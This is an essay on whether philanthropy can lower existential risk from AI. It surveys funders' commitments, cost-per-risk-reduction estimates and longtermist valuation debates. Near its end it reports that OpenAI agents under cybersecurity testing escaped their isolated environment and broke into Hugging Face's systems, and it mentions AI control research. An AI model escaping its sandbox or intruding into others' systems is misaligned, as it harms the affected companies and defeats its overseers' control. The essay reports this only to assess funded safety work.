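# Whether donations can reduce existential risk from AI, and why money is hard to convert into progress

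## What donors want to buy, and how much money there is

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that AI causes such a catastrophe, for instance because developers lose control of systems more capable than they are, or someone uses such systems to do irreversible harm. Donors who worry about this want to buy risk reduction, meaning a fall in the absolute probability of an existential catastrophe compared with what it would have been if they had kept their money.

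Donors who want to reduce existential risk from AI can only pay for work that might reduce it, and that work is mostly of four kinds. Technical safety researchers look for ways to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and to limit the damage when the systems don't. Policy researchers work out what rules governments could impose on AI companies, and advocates press for those rules. Training programmes bring new people into the field. Independent testers measure what AI models can do and how they behave, so that governments and the public don't have to rely on the developers' claims.

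Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), describes several recent grants in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published after August 2026. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, and calls this its largest AI safety grant. Its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and runs benchmarks, is to get $68 million over three years. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million, 12 days after the first conversation, to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that would draw top mathematicians into safety work.

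### From a grant to better odds

Several things must happen before the $160 million for Resolution lowers any risk. First, Irving has to find researchers who can do the work, and the grant adds little if they would have done the same work elsewhere. Those researchers must then get results, which they may not, since the field is unsolved. Next, an AI company or a government has to decide something differently because of the results, say by adopting a new method, delaying a release or writing a rule. Finally, that decision has to reduce the risk. If every company adopts a safety technique that catches only the faults engineers would have fixed anyway, the risk stays the same.

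There are four steps between the donation and the thing the donor wanted, and each can fail. If each had a one-half chance of succeeding, independently of the others, one grant in sixteen would succeed. The true probabilities are unknown and surely differ from grant to grant, but multiplying them shows how a donor can be right about the danger and about the talent of the people funded, and still achieve nothing. Worse, the work could get through all four steps and increase the risk. The first full public argument on the subject included that charge.

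### The 2012 argument over the Singularity Institute

The Singularity Institute, a small charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted to develop a theory of "Friendly" AI, which would explain how to give a machine far more intelligent than humans goals that humans could live with. Its supporters repeatedly asked GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, to assess it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run GiveWell, wrote on its blog (2010) that AI carried enormous risks that deserved serious discussion, but that he did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for a donor.

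Karnofsky (2012) gave his full reasons on 11 May 2012 in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*. He argued that the Institute's work would most likely have no effect on the risk, and that if it had one, it would increase the risk. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% if the Institute built a superintelligent machine with a supposedly Friendly goal, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument that the goal was safe. His reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He thought it safer to build AI as a "tool" like Google Maps, which calculates routes and displays them but doesn't drive the car. He complained that the Institute assumed advanced AI would be an "agent" that acts on its own calculations, and so encouraged the more dangerous design. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction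 between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or nonsensical, since the Institute was theorising about machines whose nature no one yet knew.

The rest of Karnofsky's case concerned the organisation itself, and this part applies most easily to donors today. He saw few impressive endorsements, few publications per person, and no clear measures by which the Institute had agreed to be judged. In 2009 a thief had taken $118,803 from it, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080. Supporters often told him that with stakes this high, even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. He rejected that as a form of "Pascal's mugging", an argument in which a minute probability of an enormous payoff overrides everything else one knows, and noted that the Institute's leading figures rejected it too. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to put the money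 aside in a fund with "existential risk" in its name and wait for better organisations. He expected withholding the money to do more for the Institute's own mission than donating it, because the Institute would then have a reason to improve.

Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, had read a draft and agreed with much of the criticism of the Institute's past competence. In his full reply on 10 July 2012, he argued that reforming the Institute would be easier than replacing it, because it had already gathered donors, attention and talent in a field with very few potential recruits. He also argued that someone will build agents rather than just tools because agents are more powerful, and that even if six teams are careful, a seventh may not be. To show what money would buy, he pointed to his series of posts, *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction*, each of which set out a concrete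 proposal with a cost estimate. The proposals included a scholarly wiki on AI risk, short primers, outreach to young mathematicians and programmers, work to make AI researchers more conscious of safety, and strategic research.

Donors can see from a list of priced activities what their money would pay for, but not whether the activities would lower the risk. One reader asked Muehlhauser why anyone should believe that the Institute could convert money into lower risk at all. He answered that he had cited the Institute's experience and donor base only to argue that growing it was better than starting a rival. He added that he would leave if he stopped believing it could reduce risk given money. Karnofsky did not think it was enough for the problem to be important and for the Institute to compare well with other AI-risk groups. He wanted it to compare well with every charity that asks for donations,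 and he thought that the broader its mission, the more impressive its team had to be, since donors would have less else to go on.

The two men had different baselines in mind. Muehlhauser's comparison is the relevant one for a donor who is already certain to give to AI safety, but not for one who might instead buy malaria nets or keep the money in the bank.

In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's best-known researcher, wrote that its recent improvements could not have happened without more funding than in earlier years. His colleague Muehlhauser disagreed, saying that many of the changes had cost very little and that others had cost less than the Institute had spent on less useful things. Yudkowsky then clarified that he had not been able to run the organisation himself, and that the money had kept it alive, with some room for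 risk, until it found someone who could. Both accounts may well be true. In Yudkowsky's, the donations gave the Institute time, and a person nobody had planned for fixed it.

Later events support each side on a different technical point. AI companies did build agents, as Muehlhauser expected, and the attack on Hugging Face is an example of what can follow. But today's models get their behaviour from training on data, and nobody writes into them the kind of explicit goal that the Institute's theory was about, which seems closer to Karnofsky's prediction. Neither point shows whether donating to the Institute in 2012 lowered the risk. The argument did affect where money went afterwards. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell, later said that Karnofsky's post and its own conversations with MIRI had helped inform its view of AI risk. Muehlhauser now works for the same funder under its new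 name, and was one of the two grantmakers who recommended the $68 million for Epoch AI.

### Money committed, pledged and held

In 2009 the Institute's budget was about half a million dollars. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed about 650 times as much, $352 million, to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training and recruitment). Far larger sums may come from the wealth of the AI companies. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) gives the size of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (Khaleej Times, 2026) includes a Reuters calculation of the holdings of Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Anthropic announced its own fund on 18 October (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Some of this money is much closer to becoming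 grants than the rest.

| Money | Amount | State | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety, 2024 | $168 million | Committed | Coefficient Giving |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety, 2025 | $351 million | Committed | Coefficient Giving |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety, 2026 | Over $1 billion | Expected by the funder for the full year | Coefficient Giving |
| Anthropic co-founders, 80% of a stake of nearly $150 billion | Nearly $120 billion | Pledged; value estimated at the listing price | Khaleej Times |
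| Anthropic's fund, 5% of its shares | About $75 billion at a company value of $1.5 trillion | Planned, subject to stockholder approval | Anthropic |
| OpenAI Foundation, 26% of OpenAI | About $130 billion | Held as shares; value estimated | Olson |

None of these figures measures money spent. Coefficient Giving's commitments come closest, but it counts a grant such as Epoch AI's when it commits the money, and the grant then pays for work over several years. Its figures may also leave out some grants for AI policy, which the category does not mention. Coefficient Giving says the main limit on its impact is its staff's time.

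The value of the co-founders' pledge depends on Anthropic's share price. In January 2026, *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) cited an estimate of $3.7 billion for each co-founder, which would have made the pledge worth about $21 billion. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, at $83 a share, the pledge was worth almost six times that. Little of it is cash yet. The founders sold a little over 23 million shares in the listing, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), for about $1.9 billion at the offer price, and they are not obliged to give away those proceeds first. Fore also reports critics' complaint that most signatories of the Giving Pledge, a similar promise by other billionaires, have not yet followed through.

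Prices can also fall. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that, before the listing, prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October, but some valued it at as little as $1.1 trillion after technology shares fell on 5 November. By those estimates, a 5% stake fell from as much as $100 billion to as little as $55 billion in about five weeks. At the end of the first day's trading, the company was worth about $1.3 trillion counting only shares already issued, or $1.8 trillion including those it may still have to issue.

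The same caution applies to the OpenAI Foundation's $130 billion, which assumes that OpenAI is worth $500 billion. The Paypers reports that OpenAI has been seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If the Foundation still owned 26% at that price, its stake would be worth about $325 billion, though new investment usually dilutes existing owners' stakes. The Foundation also appoints OpenAI's board, so it is supposed to oversee a company whose success increases the value of its own endowment.

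### How much of it is for AI risk

Probably only a minority of Anthropic's new fund, and possibly a small one, will go toward reducing existential risk from AI. Anthropic's example of what the fund might address is AI's effects on jobs, possibly through large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups. It intends to keep its safety research inside the company. It also rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, which excludes part of the policy work that AI safety donors support. The board can choose to add a further 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* notes that the company hasn't disclosed the baseline, how it will govern the fund, who will be eligible, or when the fund will pay out.

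Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the "public good", according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. The new fund accounts for 5 points of this, and the co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their 10% stake accounts for about 8, so about 7 must come from employees' pledges and the company's matching donations. "Public good" is a wide category. When Dario Amodei, the chief executive, explained the founders' pledge in January, the danger he described was a concentration of wealth that would break society.

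There is still reason to expect some of the money to reach AI risk. According to Olson, Anthropic's founders and some of its staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to wherever they do the most good. Much of the AI safety field grew up around that movement. Even one per cent of the co-founders' pledge and the planned fund together would be nearly $2 billion, about twice what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that charities are already planning for the money. Coefficient Giving says it is expanding the field partly so that organisations can use such money well if it comes, though it calls both the amount and the timing unclear.

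This funding is small compared with what the industry spends. The largest technology companies together plan several hundred billion dollars of capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centres and chips for AI. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is well under 1% of that. Anthropic alone raised more than $107 billion in November from its listing and a private sale of shares. These comparisons can exaggerate donors' disadvantage, because researchers cost less than data centres, AI companies fund some safety research themselves, and a good rule or test can cost less than the machines it applies to. But the companies can outbid almost any donor for the same researchers and computing power, and they can afford to oppose a rule they dislike.

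## What a reduction in risk costs, and how the estimates are made

Whether $1 billion a year is a lot to spend on AI safety depends on how much risk it removes. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe is 10% if a donor keeps her money and 9.99% if she donates it. Her donation reduces the risk by one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point), and the cost of that reduction is the amount she gave. She can only do one or the other, so every estimate of this kind compares the real world with a hypothetical one.

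A donor needs to know how much the next basis point of risk reduction would cost, which may differ a lot from the average cost so far. If a field's first $100 million paid for its best researchers, and the next $100 million would pay for people the good groups turned down, the average makes further donations look more effective than they would be.

The price of reducing risk is also different from its value. A course of antibiotics that saves a life may cost only a few dollars. Likewise, reducing existential risk by a basis point could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars and cost $100 million, or it could be impossible to buy at any price. Much of the writing on this subject estimates the value, and readers easily mistake the result for a price.

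### What "reliably" can mean

People who ask whether donations reliably reduce risk may want to know whether they are good on average, whether a particular donation is likely to work, or whether anyone can check afterwards that it did. The answers to these questions can differ. For example, a single mosquito net will probably not save a life, since most children who sleep without one survive anyway. But nets save lives on average, and researchers can verify this by comparing villages that received them with villages that didn't.

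An AI safety grant might have only a 5% chance of achieving anything and still be good on average, if it would reduce risk enough when it succeeds. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant, so a donor can't check its effect on risk. Donors will therefore find almost nothing to fund unless they are willing to trust someone's estimate of the average effect, in which case they will find plenty.

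### The basic calculation

Most estimates, however elaborate, come down to a product of three numbers:

*reduction in risk = (chance that the donation makes the project happen) × (chance that the project succeeds) × (fall in risk if it succeeds)*

Take a $10 million grant to a group that wants to build a test for deceptive behaviour in AI models. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody else would have funded the work, and a 10% chance that the test works and companies act on the results, which would lower existential risk by 0.1 percentage points. Multiplying these three numbers gives an expected reduction of 0.005 percentage points, or half a basis point, so the grant costs $20 million per basis point.

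If one of the three inputs is really ten times smaller, the price is $200 million, and if two are, it is $2 billion. If someone overestimates each input by a factor of only three, the true price is 27 times their estimate, or $540 million. Donors' errors are also likely to lean towards optimism, because donors fund the projects with the best estimates, and a project often has the best estimate because somebody overestimated it. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse.

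The donor knows the cost exactly. She can learn something about the chance that the project would have happened anyway by asking other funders or following up applicants they rejected. She can use past projects to estimate how often groups like this one finish what they propose. Those projects are much weaker evidence of how often a company then changes its behaviour, and she can only guess how much the risk would fall.

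That guess also depends on how large the risk was to begin with. A fall of 0.1 percentage points is 1% of a 10% risk. Someone who agreed that the test would remove 1% of the risk from AI, but put the total risk at 0.1%, would estimate a fall of 0.001 percentage points. The price would then be $2 billion per basis point, a hundred times higher, even though both estimates assume the same project cost and the same proportional reduction in risk.

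Some advisers recommend charities without estimating what a reduction in risk costs. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, published a report on advanced AI in 2024. The announcement, *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*, recommended four organisations, which between them work on resilience to disasters, government capacity, coordination between the main players, and technical safety. It gives reasons to think the problem is urgent and neglected, but doesn't estimate how much risk a donation would remove. The report's author, Tom Barnes, estimated on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, that the world spends $1 on AI safety for every $250 on making AI more capable. He also estimated that safety spending was about $100 million in 2023.

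Spending can be counted only roughly, but it is still easier to measure than risk. Low spending may mean that funders have overlooked good projects, or that they have looked and found few. The same spending figure fits both explanations, but reducing risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) would cost much more if good projects are scarce.

### Prices that people have put forward

The best-known collection of prices comes from an online discussion, *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021), in which the researcher Linchuan Zhang asked how much effective altruists should be willing to pay to reduce existential risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). He counted any catastrophe that would permanently destroy more than half of the future's potential value. He wanted a figure that organisations could use as a cut-off. If a basis point is worth $100 million,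 and asteroids pose a total existential risk of about one in a million this century, then eliminating that risk is worth only about $1 million, and more expensive projects should wait.

| Who answered | Dollars per basis point | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang | About $100 million, or $300 million if the project is urgent | A project that funders had recently come round to supporting, with adjustments |
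| A respondent | $25 million if well directed, $50 million as money is really spent | How much funding he would be willing to see the field lose |
| A respondent | $154 million | His guess at the risk if the movement had $2 billion less |
| A respondent | $34 million to $340 million | Somebody else's guess at how AI and similar grants compare with global health grants |
| A respondent | About $1 billion | "Very rough gut estimate" |
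| Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, as Zhang worked it out from an interview | $20 billion | A programme to speed up responses to new pathogens, which she regarded as a conservative floor |

The highest of these estimates is 800 times the lowest. Cotra meant her figure as a price that almost any good project should beat, and without it the highest is still 40 times the lowest. None of the respondents had measured a change in risk, and most said so. The respondent who estimated $34 million to $340 million began by saying that his method was wrong. He started from a guess by Benjamin Todd, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund did 10 to 100 times as much good as global health grants, then worked backwards to the reduction in risk that would make this true.

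The respondent who first thought of $50 million changed his mind after asking himself whether he would take $100 million away from the organisations working on these risks in exchange for a basis point of risk reduction. He decided he certainly wouldn't, because the Long-Term Future Fund had spent less than $6 million in its entire history and he thought $100 million, granted reasonably well, would do more. His estimate fell by half because he asked about losing money instead of spending it, which suggests that such estimates have little support.

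The $154 million answer is useful because its author gave his guesses for several amounts of funding. He put the chance of catastrophe within 100 years at 10% if the movement kept all of its roughly $50 billion, 10.13% if it lost $2 billion, and 17% if it lost everything. By those numbers, the whole $50 billion reduces the risk by 700 basis points, at an average of about $71 million each, while the last $2 billion reduces it by only 13, at $154 million each. The marginal cost is more than twice the average, though both come from guesses he made in one sitting.

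Zhang based his own estimate of $100 million on a project he declined to name, which funders had first rejected and later supported without much new evidence. He then raised the figure because he thought he might be biased towards the project, and raised it again because he expected more money to come into the field. Because the second increase depended on what donors could afford to pay, the resulting figure does not measure what the money achieves. He told a reader that the estimates were for current margins and did not assess what the movement's spending had achieved so far. In September 2022 he added that his figures were "very not robust", that he saw more reasons to go higher than lower, and that he worried people would base large decisions on them.

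Someone also asked him whether the same rate held for small gifts, so that $100,000 would be a fair price for a thousandth of a basis point. He said yes in principle, but he didn't know how anyone could robustly estimate so small an effect, and at that size the time spent finding and assessing the project becomes a large part of the cost.

At $100 million per basis point, the $1 billion or more that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026 would reduce risk by about ten basis points, which sounds possible. The Anthropic co-founders' pledge of nearly $120 billion would reduce it by about 12 percentage points, more than the entire risk estimated by the respondent who gave the $154 million figure. Donations can't remove more risk than exists, so the cost per basis point must rise as spending grows, but nobody knows how soon.

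### How the shape of the uncertainty changes the price

Multiplying three numbers works for a single project. In *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024), Michael Dickens, a donor who publishes the reasoning behind his gifts, modeled the whole field instead. He compared giving to voting. A vote changes the result only if the others are tied, and a donation to alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) changes the result only if the field would otherwise have fallen just short of the total it needed. His median guess was that solving alignment would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion. A donation could still matter despite that gap, because he was very unsure of both figures and there was some chance that the true cost was close to the amount spent.

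An example with invented numbers, which are not Dickens's, shows how much the result depends on this. Suppose the world spends $1 billion, the median guess at the cost of solving the problem is $100 billion, and there is a one-in-six chance that the true cost is below $10 billion. If the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve, the next $10 million raises the chance of success by about 0.023 percentage points. If success would cut existential risk by 10 percentage points, reducing the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) costs about $43 million. If the estimator is a little surer of the same median, and gives a one-in-six chance that the cost is below $32 billion, the price rises to $8.6 billion, 200 times higher. The only difference is how unlikely the estimator thinks it is that the problem will turn out to be easy, and no evidence available today can settle that to within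 a factor of 200.

Using what he called "made-up numbers", Dickens estimated that donations to policy work did about three times as much good as donations to research. The ratio rose above 1,000 with somewhat more pessimistic inputs, and fell below one with a nearly even chance of solving alignment without government intervention. He disclosed that he had decided to give to policy before he built the model, and that he would have changed the model if its result had contradicted that decision, provided he could find a reasonable way to do so. Other modellers probably do the same. Such a model can still show donors which of their beliefs their choice depends on, which in Dickens's case was the belief that research alone would probably fail.

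Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built a cross-cause model that compares existential risk projects with global health and animal welfare projects. Users enter the chance that a project has no effect and the chance that, if it has one, it makes a catastrophe more likely. The basic formula omits the possibility of harm. In the $10 million example, a 5% chance of raising the risk by the same 0.1 percentage points would double the price to $40 million, and a 10% chance would leave no expected reduction.

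Researchers at Rethink Priorities also calculated that, for a donor who cares only about the average result, a project must reduce existential risk by more than 1.5 basis points per billion dollars to do ten times as much good as the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes nets. That is a maximum of about $670 million per basis point, and most of the answers to Zhang are lower. But when the researchers used the organisation's own estimates of how much suffering and pleasure animals can feel, only the most implausible of the existential risk projects they considered came out ten times better than campaigns to free hens from cages. Both comparisons used the same cost of reducing risk, so a donor who accepts a cost estimate still has to decide what else she would do with the money.

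### What a basis point is worth

A project can also look like a bargain at an absurd price. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, argue that the most important feature of many present choices is their effect on the far future. One of their examples is a programme to find every remaining asteroid more than ten kilometres across. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, spending $1.2 billion on this would lower the chance of extinction in the next hundred years by one in 300 billion. At that rate a basis point would cost $36 quadrillion, or about 300 times what the world produces in a year. (Nobody could buy a whole one, because the entire risk from asteroids is much smaller than that.)

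According to the same summary, the programme is a spectacular success, with about 300,000 additional lives for every $100. This estimate is based on an expected future population of 10<sup>24</sup>, a trillion trillion people. One in 300 billion of that number is more than three trillion lives. By the two philosophers' figure, then, tiny reductions in risk may be worth a great deal to a donor who values future people equally, and asteroid detection is among the most expensive ways to get them.

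Anyone who starts from the value of reducing risk must first decide how much value extinction would destroy. *Thresholds 1*, which tries to set the most that a recommended charity should spend per unit of risk reduction, begins with six estimates of this and calls their range "truly incredible". Several people responded to Zhang's question by estimating this value instead. One multiplied 7 billion people by $5,000, roughly what it costs to save a life through the best health charities, and got $3.5 billion for a basis point, even without counting future people. Another took a population of 10 billion, valued each person's year at $10,000, and discounted the future at 3% a year, which gave $333 billion. With a discount rate of 0.01%, he got $100 trillion. A third proposed paying up to the full dollar value of the lives that a project would be expected to save. Zhang objected that cost and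 value are different, and that the movement had far less money than this formula implied.

Economists have usually asked what governments should pay, which avoids the argument about the far future. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that longtermists should ask governments only for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts what citizens would pay to lower their own chance of dying. They think voters could accept this policy, but not heavy sacrifices for people who may never exist. They also think it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a fully longtermist policy.

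The economist Charles Jones uses the same kind of valuation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025). He calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's income per head. Reducing the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) is therefore worth $1,000 a person, or about $340 billion for the US population. If the danger falls within the next two decades, he says, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, "depending on the effectiveness of such investment". In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

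His conclusion depends heavily on how effective he assumes spending to be. His baseline has a 1% risk of extinction. He assumes that no amount of spending could remove more than half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. When he varies the assumptions, the removable share ranges from none of the risk to all of it. This is a sensible way to explore a question nobody can answer yet. The results show what a government should do if spending works to a given degree, but they aren't evidence that it does.

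Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of extinction an ideal planner would accept for the growth that AI might bring. In one case, the planner can forgo advanced AI and have consumption grow at 1.75% a year forever, or build it and get 30% growth, with some chance that it kills everyone immediately. The planner is indifferent when the chance of extinction equals 1 − W<sub>0</sub>/W<sub>A</sub>, where W<sub>0</sub> is total welfare without AI and W<sub>A</sub> is total welfare with AI if all goes well.

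The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists express as a coefficient of risk aversion. With a discount rate of 3% and a coefficient of 0.7, the planner would build the AI at any risk of extinction short of certainty. At 1, the planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction. At 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the tolerable risk is about 0.28%. (The figure in their text is 0.0028%, but their table lists 0.0028 as a probability.) At 2, it is about 0.001%. The tolerable risk drops sharply just above 1 because welfare then has a ceiling. People who are already comfortable gain little from becoming a thousand times richer, and they lose everything if they die. Growiec and Prettner warn that economists have little experience of applying such utility functions to extinction.

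They conclude that the world is investing far too little in AI safety and alignment research. Their comparison supports the claim that the danger matters enormously, but a larger research budget also requires that the extra research would reduce the danger by enough to justify the cost. Someone with an incurable disease might pay everything she owns for a cure, but that doesn't justify buying treatments that won't cure her. They acknowledge that the planner could also choose not to build the technology if the risk can't be brought low enough. Dickens reached a similar view as a donor, and gave his money to advocates of slowing down because he didn't expect the research to succeed in time.

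### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that calculations like Greaves and MacAskill's greatly exaggerate the value of reducing existential risk, partly because they treat a reduction in this century's risk as a reduction for all time. Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, has claimed that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least as much as saving a hundred million lives today. That is plausible if humanity goes on to have an enormous future. But a donation today mostly affects the dangers of the next few decades, and humanity must survive every later danger as well. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, it would have to keep the average existential risk below about two in a million per century. Few people who worry about AI believe the risk is close to that low.

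Thorstad makes the point with a simple model in which every century of human life has value *v* and carries a risk *r* of catastrophe. The future is then worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which equals four centuries like this one at a risk of 20% per century and nearly a thousand at 0.1%. A donor who lowers the risk in the present century alone by *d* adds *dv*/*r*. Even removing this century's risk completely, so that *d* equals *r*, would add only *v*, the value of one century.

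This means that the more dangerous someone believes the coming centuries to be, the less she should pay to get through this one, even though that pessimism is often why she wants to donate. At a constant risk of 20% per century, a basis point of risk reduction is worth 0.0005 of a century. At 0.1%, it is worth a tenth of a century, 200 times as much.

Thorstad also objects to population figures like 10<sup>24</sup>, which rest on the assumption that the population will keep growing until it uses all the space and resources it can reach. Birth rates have fallen in most countries as they became richer, and people may not want to have that many descendants.

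The usual reply is that the risk won't stay constant. Humanity may be passing through a "time of perils", in which it has learnt how to destroy itself but not how to prevent that. If it gets through, and the risk afterwards is one basis point per century, the future is worth about 10,000 centuries, and reducing today's risk by one basis point is worth one century. That is 2,000 times what the same reduction is worth if the later risk is 20% per century. AI strengthens this reply, because a very capable system that did what people wanted might protect them against later dangers too. Greaves and MacAskill make a related argument about "persistent states", which are conditions of the world that tend to last once they begin. Extinction is the clearest example, and a world permanently run by AI systems with particular goals might be another.

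Thorstad doubts that there is good enough evidence for such a steep and lasting fall in risk. The risk would have to drop to a tiny fraction of its present level quite soon and stay there for thousands of centuries, not just lessen after this one. AI could reduce the risk that much, but it could also give people new weapons, and the hope that it will protect everyone is a forecast about a technology that doesn't exist. His objection shows that the result of the longtermist calculation depends almost entirely on the risk in centuries we know very little about, though it doesn't refute the calculation outright.

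A donor can avoid that dispute by counting only people now alive, as Jones and as Shulman and Thornley do. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion of them, reducing its probability by one basis point saves 800,000 lives on average. At Zhang's $100 million per basis point, saving a life costs $125, and at $1 billion it costs $1,250. Both are less than the roughly $5,000 it costs through the best health charities, so a donor who believes either estimate can justify the donation without counting future generations, and Thorstad's arguments should matter little to her. At $20 billion per basis point, saving a life costs $25,000, and the case for funding AI safety over those charities depends on the claims about the distant future that Thorstad disputes.

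## What past donations produced, and why their effect on risk cannot be observed

Everyone who estimated the cost of reducing the risk by a basis point had to guess, because nobody has observed a donation lowering it. Researchers can come close to observing the effect of mosquito nets by choosing at random which villages get them first. A Cochrane review by Pryce, Richardson and Lengeler (2018) pooled five such trials and found that insecticide-treated nets cut child deaths from all causes by about 17%. Coefficient Giving has announced its largest grant ever, $276 million co-funded with GiveWell, for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. At about $5,000 a life, the grant should save about 55,000 people. The true number could be quite different, since nets wear out and mosquitoes become resistant, but researchers can collect data there to check the estimate.

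An existential catastrophe happens at most once, so there are no earlier ones from which to estimate a rate. It may also come decades after the grant, or never. Suppose again that a donation lowers the risk from 10% to 9.99%. To detect that effect by the usual standards of a medical trial (a 5% significance level and 80% power), researchers would need about 140 million worlds in which the donor gave the money and as many in which she kept it. We have only one world, and humanity's survival in it would be almost no evidence that the donation worked. Survival has a probability of 90.01% if the donation worked and 90% if it did nothing, so observing it should raise the donor's odds that the donation worked by about a hundredth of one per cent.

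Donors therefore track what they can count, such as the papers a group publishes, the people it trains, the laws that pass and the safety policies that AI companies adopt. The easiest of these to count, such as papers and trainees, are the least directly connected to the risk.

### The successes that Coefficient Giving claims

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives nine examples of what the funder calls "philanthropic wins" from ten years of grants, and uses them to argue that well-aimed philanthropy can meaningfully reduce the worst risks from AI. The post appealed to people who could give at least $250,000 a year, so its writers had good reason to pick their best cases, which makes it a good place to look for a donation that changed an important decision.

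Two of the cases are tests of dangerous abilities. Coefficient Giving supported Percy Liang of Stanford University to create Cybench, a set of hacking tasks for AI models, and supported LAB-Bench, which covers biology research. Evaluators use both to test new models before release. Without the grants, they would probably have used other tests, since AI companies and government institutes need them and can write their own. The grants probably made public tests that no company controlled available sooner. Coefficient Giving doesn't name a company that delayed or restricted a model because of a score on either test. It mentions that GPT-5 reached OpenAI's internal "High" threshold for biological and chemical misuse, the sort of result that should change a company's behaviour, but doesn't connect this to LAB-Bench.

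The case that Epoch AI would not have done its work without donors is stronger, because Coefficient Giving points out that companies often have little commercial reason to publish data on AI progress. As evidence of Epoch's success, Coefficient Giving cites mentions in major newspapers, by the UK government and in the 2025 International AI Safety Report, along with an award from a *New York Times* columnist. These show that people read Epoch's work, but not whether it led to better decisions. AI companies and their investors can use the data too, and Coefficient Giving quotes praise from Nat Friedman, a technology investor.

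A third group of grants went to think tanks such as RAND and the Center for New American Security. Coefficient Giving describes their research on ways to enforce rules through AI chips and to stop thieves from copying a trained model, but it doesn't describe any rule or company practice that resulted.

The strongest example is probably Redwood Research, whose researchers pioneered work on AI control, meaning safety measures designed to hold even if the model tries to defeat them. The UK government's AI Security Institute now works on this too, so a government has put staff and money into an idea that donors paid to develop. Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to Redwood totalling $9.42 million when Redwood was new, and later another $10.7 million over 18 months. Redwood received a further $36 million in November 2025, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon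 Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that this infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He is very likely right about Redwood as an organisation. But without donations, the same researchers might still have developed the idea of AI control inside an AI company, or someone else might have thought of it two years later. In that second case, the donors bought a two-year head start, which could matter enormously if models that try to defeat their safeguards arrive within those two years, and hardly at all if they arrive in 2040.

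### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

A more recent case is better documented. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two of them, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra (formerly of Open Philanthropy), worked for METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, was a Redwood employee under contract to METR.

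Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, gives one donor too much credit by calling Coefficient Giving's $36 million for Redwood "the grant that bought the investigation". Coefficient Giving made the grant eight months before the attack, and Redwood supplied one of the three investigators. METR led the work, and it doesn't name Coefficient Giving among its supporters, who include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative based at TED), several foundations and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the Audacious money was for methods of assessing whether AI systems can act as autonomous agents, and for helping the companies and governments that run the tests.

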